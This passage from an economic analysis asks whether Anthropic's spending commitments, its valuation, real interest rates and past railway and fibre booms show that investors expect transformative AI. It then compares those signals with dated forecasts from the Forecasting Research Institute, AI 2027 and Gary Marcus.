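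Amazon's and Google's own investments can't pay for most of these contracts, although critics call the arrangements circular deals. Even if the two companies invested the full $76 billion they have promised and Anthropic spent all of it with them, it would cover only about a third of the $224.5 billion or more that Anthropic had committed to spend with them by the October filing. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, and both suppliers lose if it doesn't.

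Loans for AI chips also don't necessarily show that lenders are confident in AI. In one type of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt, so lenders need confidence in Broadcom's finances more than in Claude's prospects. Two such deals, of $35 billion and $63 billion, had become public by late October.

Sales of current models can also justify a lot of spending. Anthropic's current revenue would almost cover its next year of computing bills, and more companies could adopt Claude even if it never improved. Sales explain research spending less well, and research takes up most of Anthropic's computing budget. A company that didn't expect better models would have little reason to spend so much on research. But with rivals a few months behind, Anthropic has to keep improving Claude just to keep its customers,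 so its research spending implies that it expects progress to continue, but not necessarily to accelerate.

### What a share price requires

In its prospectus, Anthropic in effect values the market it hopes to serve at $40 trillion. According to Mint, this figure estimates all the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. It measures the work that AI might one day do, but doesn't predict how much of it AI will do, when, or at what price. SpaceX had claimed a $28.5 trillion market in its own prospectus a few months earlier. Such figures help companies sell shares, but don't commit anyone to anything.

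A valuation is better evidence, because investors have paid real money. In June 2026, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, worked out what Anthropic would have to achieve to be worth the $965 billion that investors had just paid. He assumed that they want 12% a year and that cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. If $F$ is the free cash flow in 2030, a simplified version of the calculation is:

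$$\text{value in 2026} = \frac{F}{(0.12 - 0.03) \times 1.12^4}$$

A cash flow of $135 billion gives about $950 billion. Rolfes estimated the required cash flow at $120 billion to $135 billion, which he thought would take revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That revenue is only about 1% of the $40 trillion market, but reaching it from $50 billion a year would take roughly sevenfold growth in four years, which no software company has sustained at this size.

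By early December the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, revenue in 2030 would have to reach $500 billion to $650 billion, seven to ten times the third-quarter pace.

Profit margins matter as much as growth. Rolfes counted all computing, including training, as a cost of sales, and said the price required a margin of 40% to 50%. By that measure, Anthropic's margin was about 52% in the second quarter, when it was paying a discounted introductory rate for SpaceX's chips, and about 41% in the third. In his pessimistic case, the margin stays below 35%, revenue still reaches $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030, and the company is worth $180 billion to $290 billion. Shareholders could therefore lose most of their money even if Anthropic's sales doubled or tripled and its models kept improving.

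A share price is also an average over many possible outcomes. If Anthropic had a 20% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth $500 billion, its expected value would be $1.4 trillion, the same as if it were certain to be worth $1.4 trillion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, said that there wasn't "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its projections. thezvi, who quotes him, considers the projections modest in many ways and offers to bet on them. An investor who half agreed with Marcus could still reasonably buy the shares.

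### What interest rates add

Interest rates might indicate what investors expect of AI without depending on any company's profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to attract savings. Expecting AI to kill everyone has the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Share prices are harder to interpret, since rapid growth could raise them and extinction would make shares worthless.

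In the simplest version, the real rate $r$ depends on people's impatience $\rho$, on the growth of consumption $g$, and on $\sigma$, which measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

With an impatience of 1% and $\sigma$ equal to 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, they found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. In an earlier post, they had concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

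Real rates have risen since then. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year US rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. By August it was around 3%, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Halperin thinks markets do not confidently expect 30% growth soon. He adds that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

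The 31% applies only if investors are certain. Suppose they see a 25% chance that in ten years growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year and stay there. After 20 years of such growth, people would be more than 100 times richer than otherwise, and a bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Buyers would therefore pay about 25% less for a 30-year bond, which raises its real rate by only about one percentage point a year. So a real rate of 3% is compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI within a few decades. Shorter bonds are more revealing. If investors saw the same 25% chance of the jump coming in three years, the ten-year real rate would rise by about 2.3 points.

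AI spending can also raise interest rates directly. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Citing both the investment boom and the higher rates as signs of coming growth may therefore count the same evidence twice. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes much of the year's rise to the extra demand that AI spending creates in an economy already near full capacity. The two-year yield rose by 1.17 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.49, which fits a boom today better than a belief in explosive growth later. Morningstar expects yields to fall by 2029, because companies will either cut jobs to earn a return on AI or cut their AI spending.

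Dolan argues in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* that both the investment and a long-term rise in productivity are lifting rates. But Mint's *Why economists think higher bond yields are here to stay* (2026) reports that forecasters surveyed by the Wall Street Journal in October raised their predictions for yields while hardly changing those for growth. And in a February poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

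Even the direction of the effect is in dispute. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, good news about AI should have pushed yields up.

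In the standard model, the falls mean that investors lowered their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors became more optimistic. For example, most of the gains might go to wealthy people who save a lot, which would push rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Wachter and Wachter also combine expected long-term growth of about 7% a year with a rise of only half a point in the safe rate, because great uncertainty increases demand for safe assets. Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors are not nearly certain of explosive growth within a few years,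 but poor evidence about less extreme expectations.

### Railways and fibre

Investors have been right about a technology before and still lost money on it. In the mid-1840s Britain's Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new railway, and investors rushed to buy shares. Companies never built about a third of those lines, but they built enough to expand the network to some 6,000 miles by 1850, around three times its size in the early 1840s. Passenger journeys rose from under 30 million in 1844 to about 70 million in 1850. Over roughly the same years, railway shares fell about two thirds from their 1845 peak, because demand was too small to repay what investors had spent on competing routes.

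In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre for the internet. Many relied on a claim, spread by the network company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Researchers at AT&T found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by almost 2,000 and the second by eight. By 2002 only a few per cent of the fibre was in use, and WorldCom and its rival Global Crossing had gone bankrupt. Traffic still kept growing for decades, and video services later ran over cables whose original owners had lost their investment.

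Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the 2000 telecoms boom at about 1.5% of US output, compared with a forecast 2.4% for AI in 2026. CoBank's *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning* argues that today's market is different because the telecoms boom had too much capacity. AI has no equivalent of the unused fibre yet, as Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases of capacity show. But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will open.

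A glut of AI chips would also leave less of lasting use than the fibre glut did. Fibre laid in 1999 still worked when demand caught up, but a chip loses much of its value within about five years as better ones appear. A developer that buys chips three years too early wastes most of their useful life, even if its prediction about AI comes true.

### Forecasts with dates

Unlike investors, people who forecast AI directly have to name a date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the views of the institute's panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Under the institute's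 demanding definition, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasters of this kind have often underestimated the pace of progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Long-range forecasts have also tended to move earlier. Chow and colleagues cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 forecast and 2040 in her 2022 forecast.

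In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose staff expect much faster change, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027. Early in 2026 the project checked the scenario against events and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would stretch to about 35, moving the date to early 2028. The project also uses AI companies' revenue as an input to its forecasts. That is reasonable, since customers pay more for more capable models, but its dates are therefore not independent of the spending boom. Revenue pays for much of the computing, so a surge in demand for coding tools would both increase investment and make the forecast dates earlier.

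Sceptics have also made predictions that events can test. In 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Models have improved enormously since, though he can fairly say the unreliability he complained about remains. His forecasts for 2024 were more accurate. He expected price wars, no huge advance on GPT-4 and little lasting advantage for any company. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited investors' behaviour as evidence, arguing that interest rates and the prices of AI-related assets would be high if investors expected such AI. Both have risen sharply since. The forecast still has 17 years to run, but markets now support it less clearly.

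At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI falls short, Brundage will give $20,000 to charity, and if it succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000. At those stakes, Brundage's side is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 91%. Although the sums are small, taking that side implies far more confidence than investing the $100 billion in the example, which a company might spend on a one-in-forty chance.
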